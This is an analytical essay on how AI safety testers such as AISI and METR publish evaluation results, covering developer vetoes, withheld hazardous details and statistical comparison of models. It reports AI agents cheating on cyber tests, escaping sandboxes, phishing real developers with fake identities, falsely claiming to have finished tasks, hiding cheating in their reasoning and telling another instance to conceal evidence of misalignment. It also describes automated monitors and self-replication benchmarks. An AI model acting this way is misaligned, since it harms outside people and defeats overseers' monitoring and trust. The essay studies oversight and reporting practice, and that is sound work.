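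METR also reported that OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI could probably have stopped METR from using this information, at least until it became public, but did not. This supports METR's account of the informal understanding. However, the understanding has no legal force, and one case is not enough to establish how OpenAI would respond to a much more damaging conclusion.

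### Reports that companies could not veto

In early 2026, METR obtained better terms for a study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. That June, however, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol.

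METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. A company could leave the study without public notice until it had approved the release of any such information. Four companies finished, but readers cannot tell whether another joined and then left because it disliked what METR had written.

Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note in the text.

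METR also chose to leave out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said that its work depends on strong relationships with them, and that this had influenced its decisions about which redactions to contest. These decisions did not involve a veto, so abolishing vetoes would not have prevented them. AISI may feel similar pressure, but METR's account is not evidence of how AISI behaves.

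OpenAI had a right to redact, too, when METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state at the start that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. This statement is useful because it tells readers that the company could make cuts and that the investigators had considered their effect. However, it does not cover matters outside the scope of the investigation, which, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out, included OpenAI's own inquiry and its repairs.

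METR's work with Anthropic often reverses the roles: the company writes a risk report and METR comments on it. For a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, according to METR (2025), so METR could judge whether the cuts mattered. In May 2026, METR published a clearly unfavourable review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development, but METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR based its view partly on non-public material and described the review process in an appendix. Anthropic did not end the arrangement afterwards, or at least not for long, since METR published reviews of two sections of the company's next risk report in October and November.

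### What independence requires

AISI has explained independence mainly as the absence of conflicts of interest. In *Early lessons*, it wrote that outside testers often have legitimacy because they lack such conflicts, including when they choose which risks to examine. But a tester that chooses which risks to examine may still need the developer's approval to publish its findings.

METR gives readers some of the missing information by labelling each model evaluation a "partnership" or "no company involvement". Of the 15 evaluations on its list, 12 are partnerships, and the other three are of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR also states that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models.

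AISI has public funding, so it does not need developers' fees. But its parent ministry signed the memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and these cover the economic and scientific benefits of AI as well as its risks. The ministry therefore has an interest in good relations with companies whose products its institute may test. Nothing in the public record shows that this interest has changed a report.

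METR has called for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to assessors and the public. A standard for independence based on METR's own notes could require the tester to say who could change or block the text, who paid for the work, when the developer received the draft, and whether any redactions affected the conclusions. AISI does not appear to attach a comparable note to its reports.

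### How consent can distort the published record

A right of approval can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose an institute completes 200 tests, and half of the results are unfavourable to the developer. If developers consent to the publication of 90% of the favourable results and 40% of the unfavourable ones, the institute publishes 90 favourable and 40 unfavourable results. The published results are then 69% favourable (90 ÷ 130), although the true share is 50%.

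The size of the distortion depends on the ratio between the two consent rates. In this example, developers are 2.25 times as likely to consent to publishing a favourable result as an unfavourable one (90 ÷ 40), so the odds that a result is favourable rise from 1 to 1 among all the tests to 2.25 to 1 among the published ones. An institute can publish few results without giving a biased picture. If developers consented to publishing only 40% of each kind, the institute would publish 80 results, and half of them would be favourable.

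Readers could work out how large the distortion might be if they knew how many tests the institute had completed. In the example, they would know that 70 of the 200 results were missing. If all 70 were favourable, 20% of the full set would be unfavourable (40 ÷ 200). If all 70 were unfavourable, the share would be 55% (110 ÷ 200). This range is wide, but it includes the true figure of 50%, unlike the 31% calculated from the published results alone. An institute could publish the total without naming a model or revealing anything about a particular test.

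### The unfavourable reports of summer 2026

Developers either can't veto unfavourable reports or don't always do so, because some have been published even when the testers depended on the developer. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6 Astra before release, and it published its findings on the model's unsanctioned attacks in September 2026. A month earlier, Wijk and colleagues, who depended on access to OpenAI's records, had published their findings on the attack on Hugging Face.

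The report on Astra is the better evidence, because it came from a government institute and described behaviour in simulations that the public would probably not have heard about otherwise. The attack on Hugging Face had an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret by blocking a report. Together, the two cases are strong evidence against a strict veto on bad news about OpenAI's models. They are weaker evidence about other developers, and they cannot show how many unfavourable results remain unpublished. In the invented example, a reader who counted the institute's 40 published unfavourable results would not have known about the other 60.

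Developers may not object to every alarming result. A finding that a model is very good at hacking worries governments, but it also advertises the model's abilities. Evidence of weak safeguards has no such benefit for the company. When the government announced the Trends Report, it did not say which companies lagged behind on safeguards. Pressure from developers could explain this, but so could AISI's apparent habit of leaving out names when it compares models from many companies.

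### When the developer reports the government's findings

When a company publishes government findings in its system card, it decides which results to include and how to word them. Even if the institute wrote a careful report, readers see only the company's summary unless the institute publishes its own account.

A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose an institute tells a developer, "In three days we found one attack that defeated the safeguards on most requests. We would expect to find others with more time." The developer then writes in its system card, "Government testers identified one vulnerability, which we have fixed." This is true, but it leaves out how serious the attack was, how little time the testers had, and their warning that there were probably more. A reader would think the safeguards had done well.

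AISI has sometimes relied on companies' accounts of joint work. In September 2025 it announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had described their collaborations with AISI and CAISI, and sent readers to the companies' websites for details. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* dates the announcement to 13 September. The AISI post explained the purpose of the work and the access AISI had received, but did not list the weaknesses the testers had found in the companies' safeguards, so readers had to start with the companies' own accounts to learn about them.

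The developer's account can also be more informative. When a reader of METR's report on GPT-5 asked which version of the model METR had tested, Sato replied that it was gpt-5-thinking and that OpenAI's system card was clearer about this. A system card also comes out when a company releases a model, when many customers decide whether to use it, while an institute's own report may come later or not at all.

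It matters whether the tester can check the company's summary before it appears. AISI does not seem to have said publicly whether developers show it the passages about its work. In the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, but METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, according to noze. A tester that finds a summary misleading can object publicly afterwards only if its confidentiality terms allow it to say what the company left out.

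### Voluntary access and its critics

Critics of AISI's position argue that an institute cannot be a strong check on companies if it needs their permission to test. In its May 2024 criticism, reported by Computer Weekly, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited a Politico report that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the agreed early access to their latest models. It also thought the arrangement affected how tests were designed. Many evaluators had told it that current practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. AISI also could not stop a release or attach conditions to it, whatever it found. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that testing would be "only meaningful" if a public body had the legal power to approve products before they went on sale.

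The reply is that, without such a law, AISI would have to give up early testing if it refused to work on voluntary terms. It would then find dangerous weaknesses only after the public, including attackers, had access to the models, and it would lose the special access that developers give testers. METR makes a similar argument about the depth of access. It accepts that its evaluations are not formal oversight, but says it is useful to try out methods of outside testing without the "additional friction" of a formal relationship. Companies have given it raw reasoning and reports of internal incidents, which a tester with only public access could not have got.

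This is a good argument for accepting voluntary access until there is a law, but it does not show that voluntary access is enough. Access was missing in 2024 and interrupted in September 2026, which shows how easily a voluntary arrangement can fail. A law could require companies to provide models and remove any right to approve reports. It would probably still have to let companies protect trade secrets, so some review for confidential material would remain.

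The secrecy of the terms is a separate problem that does not require a law to solve. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and still told its readers that OpenAI had the right to approve the text. AISI could add a similar note to each report, stating whether the developer saw a draft, how long it had the draft, and what it was allowed to change.

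## Deciding which hazardous details to leave out

An institute makes its own cuts in addition to any that a developer asks for. It has to decide how much of the test to publish with the result. If AISI published a task in full, other testers could repeat it, but developers could also train models on it, and some tasks could give criminals useful information.

### Four reasons for withholding a detail

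The most obvious reason to leave out details is that they could help people misuse AI systems. In *Early lessons*, AISI wrote that testers hold sensitive information on how people could misuse AI systems, bring out harmful abilities and remove safeguards. It added that testers might produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received, which would also need protection. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its examples of hazardous information include detailed advice on acquiring a weapon or completing a critical part of an attack, and details about particular pathogens that are not widely known.

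Test integrity is a separate concern, because publishing a task weakens it as a test even if the task poses no danger to the public, such as fixing a spreadsheet. Commercial confidentiality covers what a developer tells the testers, such as how a filter works or that an unreleased model exists. National security covers what the government knows about possible attackers, and may also cover the choice of tests, since a full list would show what officials worry about most.

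Some reasons for withholding a detail last longer than others. A commercial secret may stop being one when the product goes on sale, and a private test task needs no protection after the institute retires it. An attack on a model's safeguards becomes less dangerous once the developer has fixed the weakness, although it may still work on other models. Weapon-making instructions, by contrast, stay dangerous. A reader who knew why a detail was missing could judge whether to ask for it again in a year.

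A single omission often serves several purposes. Suppose AISI finds a prompt that gets an unreleased model to help with a dangerous virology procedure. Publishing the prompt would help anyone who wanted to do the same. It would also spoil the prompt for later tests, because developers would train their models to refuse that exact wording. The prompt might show how the developer's filter works, and the choice of procedure might reveal what officials regard as a realistic route to a weapon. AISI could cite any of these four reasons, and readers would not know which one had led it to withhold the prompt.

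Institutes seldom say why they left out a particular detail. AISI's February 2024 statement names broad classes of restricted information, and its test reports are rarely more specific.

AISI does not keep every attack secret. In September 2025 it explored with the NCSC how far cybersecurity's disclosure practices could apply to AI safeguards, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. In cybersecurity, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company first and publishes once the company has had time to fix it. This works well for a flaw in one product but less well for a technique that succeeds against many models, because some developers may not fix their models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

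### What readers lose without each detail

The table lists the main parts of an agentic test. Institutes do not publish a list of their reasons for withholding details, so the reasons given here are inferred from the kinds of harm described above.

| Detail | What readers cannot judge without it | Likely reasons for withholding it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | Whether the task is fair and measures the claimed danger | Misuse, test integrity, national security | A redacted or retired task, the number of tasks and their difficulty |
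| Prompts | What the agent knew about its goal and limits | Misuse, test integrity | A summary of the instructions and the general type of any attack |
| Scaffold | Whether better tools would have raised the score | Misuse, commercial confidence | An open-source scaffold, or a list of tools and limits |
| Scoring rules | Whether partial or accidental success counted | Test integrity | The marking scheme for a sample task and the agreement between graders |
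| Transcripts | How the agent succeeded or failed | All four, and privacy | Redacted extracts and a count of each kind of outcome |
| Number of runs | How much of the result could be luck | Hardly any | None needed |
| Human baselines | Whether a score is high or low | Hardly any, apart from participants' privacy | Number of people, their expertise, time limit and average score |

The task text is the hardest detail to replace. McCaslin and colleagues show how much can be redacted, using an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps, but leave visible the four parts that an answer must contain, the kind of laboratory it should assume and the approximate length of each removed passage. They also state that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see that the test demands long, technical answers without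 learning anything useful to an attacker, but they cannot check whether the answer marked as correct is right.

A sample task can also mislead readers if the institute picks an unusually impressive one. Under the standard, testers should therefore say whether their example is typical in difficulty and in relevance to the threat.

Scaffolds and prompts matter because they affect the score. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changes both its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. An institute can publish that limit, and most instructions, without helping anyone carry out an attack. Readers usually need to know what the agent was told to do and forbidden to do, which a summary can cover.

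Without transcripts, or at least a count of outcomes, readers may not be able to tell from a success rate what happened in the tests. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent can get the flag by a shortcut instead of carrying out the attack. Unless the institute says how it treated such runs, readers may credit a model with skills that it did not use.

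The number of runs is the least hazardous item in the table and one of the most useful. A model with a true success rate of only 37% would succeed in three runs out of three about 5% of the time, whereas 30 successes in 30 runs would practically rule out a rate that low. Human baselines are similarly harmless, but reports often describe them badly. McCaslin and colleagues criticise reports that place a model above the human average without defining the level of expertise behind that average.

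### Inspect, Inspect Cyber and RepliBench

AISI has released much of its testing infrastructure. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests drawn from open benchmarks. In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems around the software, including how to isolate untrusted code and how to record calls to a developer's model. AISI said it was opening its methods and infrastructure "where we can".

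Other testers use these tools. METR has built its own platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, gave up its internal software after a three-month trial. When AISI publishes a result, outsiders can often run a comparable test in the same software, but it is still a different test if they use different tasks.

Inspect Cyber is an extension for cyber tests. According to AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, results in this field are hard to reproduce and verify, partly because each team writes its own set-up code. With the extension, a tester describes the task in one file and the computers and networks it needs in another. The tester can then easily make variants, for example with a different prompt, and check that the task has a solution. AISI had used the software internally for several months on tasks ranging from single challenges to simulations of company networks and critical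 national infrastructure. The public package includes examples of how to build small challenges and cyber ranges. AISI did not say that it was releasing the ranges on which it scores new models, so outsiders learn how AISI builds a test without seeing the tests that models have yet to take.

AISI's *RepliBench* shows how much an institute can disclose about a dangerous ability. It tests skills an AI agent would need to copy itself across the internet without human help, such as obtaining money or computing power and staying out of human control. The paper describes five of the 20 groups of tasks in a sentence or two each. In one, the agent has to sign up for an online computing account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to pass a simple identity check with a fabricated document. These descriptions explain what AISI measured without giving instructions. AISI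 also printed two identity cards that models had made, both poor enough to be harmless, which show the models' level at the time better than a score would.

AISI describes the results in more detail than the tasks. It tested seven models, and the best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, or in nine groups for the hardest versions of the tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which passes 50% when *p* is about 6.7%. A model could therefore meet the standard while failing 93 attempts out of 100. AISI loses nothing by disclosing this rule, and without it a reader would probably overestimate how reliable the models were.

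AISI also described models failing for reasons other than lack of ability. Some claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing. Others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically doubtful. Readers who had only the scores would have mistaken all of these failures for lack of skill.

AISI's post puts the number of individual tasks at 65 in the text and 86 in a diagram caption. The difference may come from an earlier version of the benchmark or from another way of counting variants. It does not change the results for the 20 groups, but it prevents readers from working out how many tasks an average group contains.

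### The incident of July 2026 as a set of disclosure choices

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. While working on the challenge AISI had set them, some of the agents had tried to deceive or compromise real people and organisations outside the test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm. On 4 August it published a post, cited here as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), along with a technical report that runs to 35 pages, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

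Before publishing, AISI told GitHub about the activity, much of which took place on the software-sharing platform. The two organisations removed what the agents had left there and notified the users the agents had contacted. AISI also got in touch with other affected parties. Removing the material first made sense because the report would otherwise have drawn attention to malicious content that was still online. Outsiders can no longer examine the original traces, however, so they have to rely on AISI's record of them.

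AISI reported that it ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. AISI also gave the number of runs for each of these two models, so readers can calculate rates. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%.

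That leaves 44 runs on five models. AISI's post does not name them, and neither does the technical report, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). AISI recorded no unsanctioned actions in these runs, but that is only partly reassuring. If all five models had taken unsanctioned actions as often as Mythos 5, the chance of seeing none in 44 runs would have been about 3 in 100,000, so as a group they almost certainly did better. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the chance would have been about 28%, so they may have been no safer than that model. Even at Mythos 5's rate, a single model with nine runs would have had about a 12% chance of a clean record. These figures treat the runs as independent, which is only roughly true because some agents used what others had left online.

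None of the four reasons seems to apply to the names of models already on the market. If some of the five were unreleased, commercial confidence would be a good reason to withhold those names. AISI may also have thought that models that had done nothing wrong did not belong in a report on an incident. Either way, it could have listed all five under letters, with the number of runs for each, so that readers knew how much evidence supported each clean record.

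The technical report also leaves out who the targets were. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* notes that AISI did not identify the software project involved in the most serious case. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from the report in which AISI replaces the names of people and accounts with labels such as "PERSON_C". The reason is presumably privacy, which is not one of the four above but is easy to justify, since these people never agreed to take part in a test. The labels still let a reader follow who did what, and real names would add little to an assessment of the models.

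AISI disclosed much more about the agents' methods. The technical report describes the main cases in sequence, with extracts from the models' output, and journalists repeated many of the specifics. AISI probably judged that attackers already knew these methods and that other testers needed to know what to watch for, though it did not give these reasons. OpenAI also made its own decision about what to disclose when it published an account of the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol.

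Deciding what to publish from the transcripts was harder. The 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record, or about 1,700 per run. AISI searched them with automated tools and had experts read selected parts. Publishing everything would have exposed the cyber ranges, the people involved and every working attack, and few readers would have finished it. Extracts were the practical substitute, but they leave readers dependent on AISI's selection.

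The selection matters most for whether readers think the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, a question AISI left open. iTnews quotes a passage in which Mythos 5 judged that GitHub was probably real, but adds that the agent seems to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise. A reader shown only one of these details would get a false impression. AISI wrote that its analysis presented "a mixed picture".

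Even the extracts of reasoning are summaries, which AISI labels as such, rather than the model's own words. The Record explains that a smaller Anthropic model writes them. At one point this smaller model appeared to refuse to continue because of the content it was asked to summarise. AISI took the refusal as evidence that the main model's reasoning was deceptive, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The refusal also suggests that AISI itself was working from summaries. If so, it could not have published the full reasoning.

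AISI disclosed its own mistakes. It had given the agents internet access without telling them how they could use it, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open access as models improved. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the task had no solution within its limits. AISI's post does not give the number of these runs. Publishing it would be harmless and would help readers judge how far the faulty prompt explains the behaviour. AISI says only that the prompt is not the whole explanation, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

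Because AISI disclosed its test settings, iTnews could add context. AISI stressed that it had switched off the developers' cyber filters and that the public could not get the models in that form. iTnews pointed out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the filters it builds into its generally available model, Fable 5. The tested set-up may therefore have been closer to what some customers use than AISI's wording suggests.

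In October 2026 AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. More details may follow, as Anthropic has said it plans to assess the transcripts itself and AISI intends to have METR carry out an independent review.

### What reporting standards ask for

The most developed standard for reports on dangerous abilities is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's results, human or other baselines, and the interpretation. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

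Many of the criteria concern details that are safe to publish. A report should give the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the number of test items and runs, and a measure of uncertainty. Testers should also state in advance what score would count as strong evidence. In one of the standard's examples, a tester states that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has them and would call for more testing.

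AISI's May 2024 results would score well on STREAM's criteria for human baselines and grading, but poorly on its criterion for model version, because AISI identified the models only by colour.

Under STREAM, a tester may leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as an AI security institute, and says so in the report. The independent party then supplies a statement about what it saw, so readers who cannot inspect a hazardous task at least know that someone outside the company has.

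How useful this is depends on how much the statement covers. Readers would learn far more from "We have seen the questions, tried a sample and found the marking sound" than from "We have seen the questions", which confirms only that the questions exist. Some of the necessary sharing already happens. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' spring 2025 reports with STREAM, notes that several developers give details of their tests to national institutes.

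McCaslin and colleagues had AISI in mind as the independent party that checks the details a company withholds. AISI cannot independently check its own reports, but it could ask a partner institute abroad or an organisation such as METR to do so. The developer of the tested model would be a poor choice because it has an interest in the result and, when the tasks are private, is the party from which AISI most needs to keep them secret.

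STREAM also acknowledges its limits. It measures how well a tester reports a test, not how good the test is, so a badly designed test can score highly if the report describes it fully. The first version does not cover cyber tests, though the paper suggests that adding them would be fairly simple. It also mentions a proposal by Staufer and colleagues for "audit cards", on which testers would record the resources they had and who reviewed their work. The cyber extension and the audit cards would both be relevant to AISI's agentic tests.

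### Whether secrecy also protects weak tests

The case for secrecy is strongest where publication could do lasting damage. Nobody can withdraw a working recipe once it is online, and most readers could not judge a laboratory protocol anyway. Private tasks also take a long time to replace. AISI, for example, spent five months on Zero Energy.

Partial descriptions may also reveal more than they used to. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited information. To the extent that agents can fill in what an author has left out, testers will have to remove more detail to get the same protection.

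The objection to this secrecy is that it also hides bad tests. A private task may be ambiguous, impossible or easy to cheat on, and outsiders cannot tell. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These comparisons fit AI companies better than AISI, which has no product to sell. But AISI also has a reputation to protect, and its staff can make honest mistakes.

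The July incident is an example of such a mistake. AISI gave some agents a faulty prompt that implied an honest solution was impossible. If those agents had given up, AISI might have recorded their failures as a lack of ability. AISI examined the runs closely because of a security alert, not because anyone had questioned a score. An outsider could not have questioned a score without seeing the prompt and the task. Through Inspect Cyber, AISI encourages testers to verify that their tasks can be solved, and after the incident it said it would add checks of this kind.

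A fault like this is especially worrying when a test is meant to reassure people. AISI uses RepliBench to argue that a model which cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot copy itself unaided. The argument fails if some of the tasks are broken, because even a capable model would fail those. Readers therefore need task details more when an institute reports that a model cannot do something than when it reports that a model can.

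Publication would not guarantee that anyone finds the errors. The contradiction about Green has been in AISI's post since May 2024, and the two task counts for RepliBench are also public. Secrecy is not the only obstacle, because AISI may have missed problems in transcripts it already had. After the incident, it began scanning about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages in total, for similar behaviour.

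An institute can answer much of the objection without publishing anything dangerous. It could have another institute attempt a sample of its private tasks and publish how many were faulty. It could release retired tasks that contain nothing hazardous, so that researchers can check old results. It could also state the reason for each omission in a report. An institute could easily defend withholding an attack prompt to prevent misuse, but would find it very hard to defend withholding the number of runs for the same reason.

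## Comparing one model with another

Even when an institute names two models and gives the number of runs, readers may be unable to tell which model did better. Institutes change the set-up from one test to the next, which changes the scores. Readers cannot tell from a model's name which set-up, or even which checkpoint, produced a score.

### The conditions that have to match

A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model solved 90% of UK AISI's cyber tasks at the level of a technical non-expert and 36% of those at the level of an apprentice. A rival model's score of 60% could therefore look much worse or much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, depending on which of these figures it was compared with.

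The number of attempts also affects a model's score. Testers often report "Pass@N", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, Sonnet scored 26.5% at Pass@1 and 32.5% at Pass@10. A single attempt can also include many guesses. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, so its single-attempt result is not comparable with a score from a test that accepts only one answer.

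The token budget limits how long an agent can keep working. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of cyber task one recent model could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours. One of AISI's cyber ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and models finished it only when AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

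An equal budget does not fully solve the problem, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Two models can have similar scores at a small limit and very different scores at a large one. METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is fine if extra spending barely changes it, but that testers otherwise need a measure that takes spending into account. Raw scores seem to be fine for health questions, since the score of every model AISI tested on one such set levelled off within its usual budget, but cyber tasks need a measure that takes spending into account.

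Scaffolds are harder to equalise. A scaffold used for every model may happen to suit one of them, but testers who adapt it to each model may work harder on some than on others. A report should therefore state which approach the testers took and how much elicitation each model received.

Models may also be tested with different safeguard settings. AISI runs some cyber tests with some safety filters disabled, and a score from such a test cannot be compared with one from the public version of another model. Tests of the safeguards themselves are comparable only if they use the same attacks on each model, and the attacks differed in the colour-labelled results of May 2024.

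Finally, testers need similar access to each model's reasoning to compare why the models succeeded or failed. AISI did not have this access in its study of cheating, although it named all five models.

### AISI's study of cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, covers three OpenAI models and two from Anthropic. AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope, or that the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. The tasks are capture-the-flag hacking challenges, so models are supposed to break into the target machine, but attacking the machine that runs the test counts as cheating.

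The label "cheating" does not imply an intention to deceive, and AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a cheating rate of 10% doesn't mean that 10% of a model's successes were false. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in its published results. Other testers' scores may include successes achieved by cheating. When CAISI searched its old transcripts, it found several cases in which models had successfully cheated on coding and cyber benchmarks.

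AISI used another language model as an automated monitor to find the attempts. The monitor read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions, and flagged any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI calls the resulting rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts, which is correct as long as few false alarms remain. AISI's post does not include the estimated miss rate.

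AISI gave the rates only in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists them and adds that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each model. The other counts in the table are calculated from the percentages, and the ranges assume that all runs were independent.

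| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11.0–17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 9.6–15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 8.5–14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 6.5–11.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 5.4–10.2% |

All five models had the same number of runs, which suggests that they took the same tasks, though AISI does not explicitly say so in its post. AISI also leaves out the number of tasks, the token budget and the scaffold.

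Models with similar rates can behave differently. OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet for answers, while Anthropic's tended to get round the restrictions of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the test runs. Summary scores in general can hide such differences. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that models with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

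AISI did not name the model in its most serious example, which was separate from the incident of 28 July. AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert. Readers cannot connect this behaviour to any row in the table or tell whether runs on the faulty task are among the 475. Including them would matter because an impossible task gives a model more reason to look for a shortcut.

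### When a difference is too small to read

GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. A reader can start checking whether chance could explain the gap by calculating the standard error of each rate, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of runs. This is √(0.141 × 0.859 ÷ 475), or about 1.6 percentage points, for GPT-5.4 and about 1.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

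The standard error of the difference is √(1.6² + 1.5²), or about 2.2 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 points. The observed difference is 1.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5.8 points in the same direction to 2.9 points in the other, and the study cannot show which model cheats more. AISI would have needed roughly 4,100 runs per model to distinguish a difference of this size from chance.

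GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview differ by 6.3 points, with a margin of about 4.0, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, three differ by more than their margin. But testing ten pairs makes it more likely that some will differ by chance. Under a stricter standard that allows for this, only the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview remains statistically significant.

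Grouping the models by company gives a somewhat clearer result. OpenAI's three models cheated in 181 of 1,425 runs (12.7%) and Anthropic's two in 80 of 950 (8.4%). This fits AISI's view that how a developer trains a model affects cheating more than the model's ability does. AISI saw no clear link between ability and cheating, though five models are too few to rule one out.

All these calculations treat the runs as independent, which they probably were not. A model that tries to cheat on a task once is likely to try again when it repeats the task. Suppose the 475 runs were five attempts at each of 95 tasks. If a model always behaved the same way on a given task, the runs would contain no more information than 95 single attempts. The margin of error on the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would then grow from 4.0 to 8.8 points, making even that gap too small to distinguish from chance.

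The truth is probably somewhere in between. If both models took the same tasks, readers could also narrow the margin by comparing the models task by task, which would remove the effect of some tasks being more tempting than others. They would need the results for each task. In May 2026, AISI allowed for differences between tasks in its cyber results by resampling both tasks and runs to calculate error bands.

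If a monitor misses more cheating by one model than by another, more runs would not correct the comparison. If it caught 90% of GPT-5.4's attempts but only half of Mythos Preview's, the true cheating rates would be nearly equal, at 15.7% and 15.6%. These detection rates are invented, but readers can't rule out a similar difference unless AISI publishes a miss rate for each model.

### Two models missing from the reasoning analysis

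AISI also asked whether testers could detect cheating by questioning a model or reading its reasoning. When asked about their conduct afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI then examined the reasoning the models had written while working, but had to leave out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to theirs.

The developer controls that access, so AISI could compare only the OpenAI models for which the company provided it. The two omitted models account for 121 of the 261 runs in which the monitor found cheating, or 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only OpenAI model left, so readers cannot tell whether the company's newer models reveal more or less of their cheating than its older ones.

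Even the results for the remaining models are hard to compare. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of its cases. Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes for each action, and can write none. In the Sol cases, there was reasoning to read, but it didn't mention the cheating. The two percentages therefore don't show that Opus hides its cheating twice as often.

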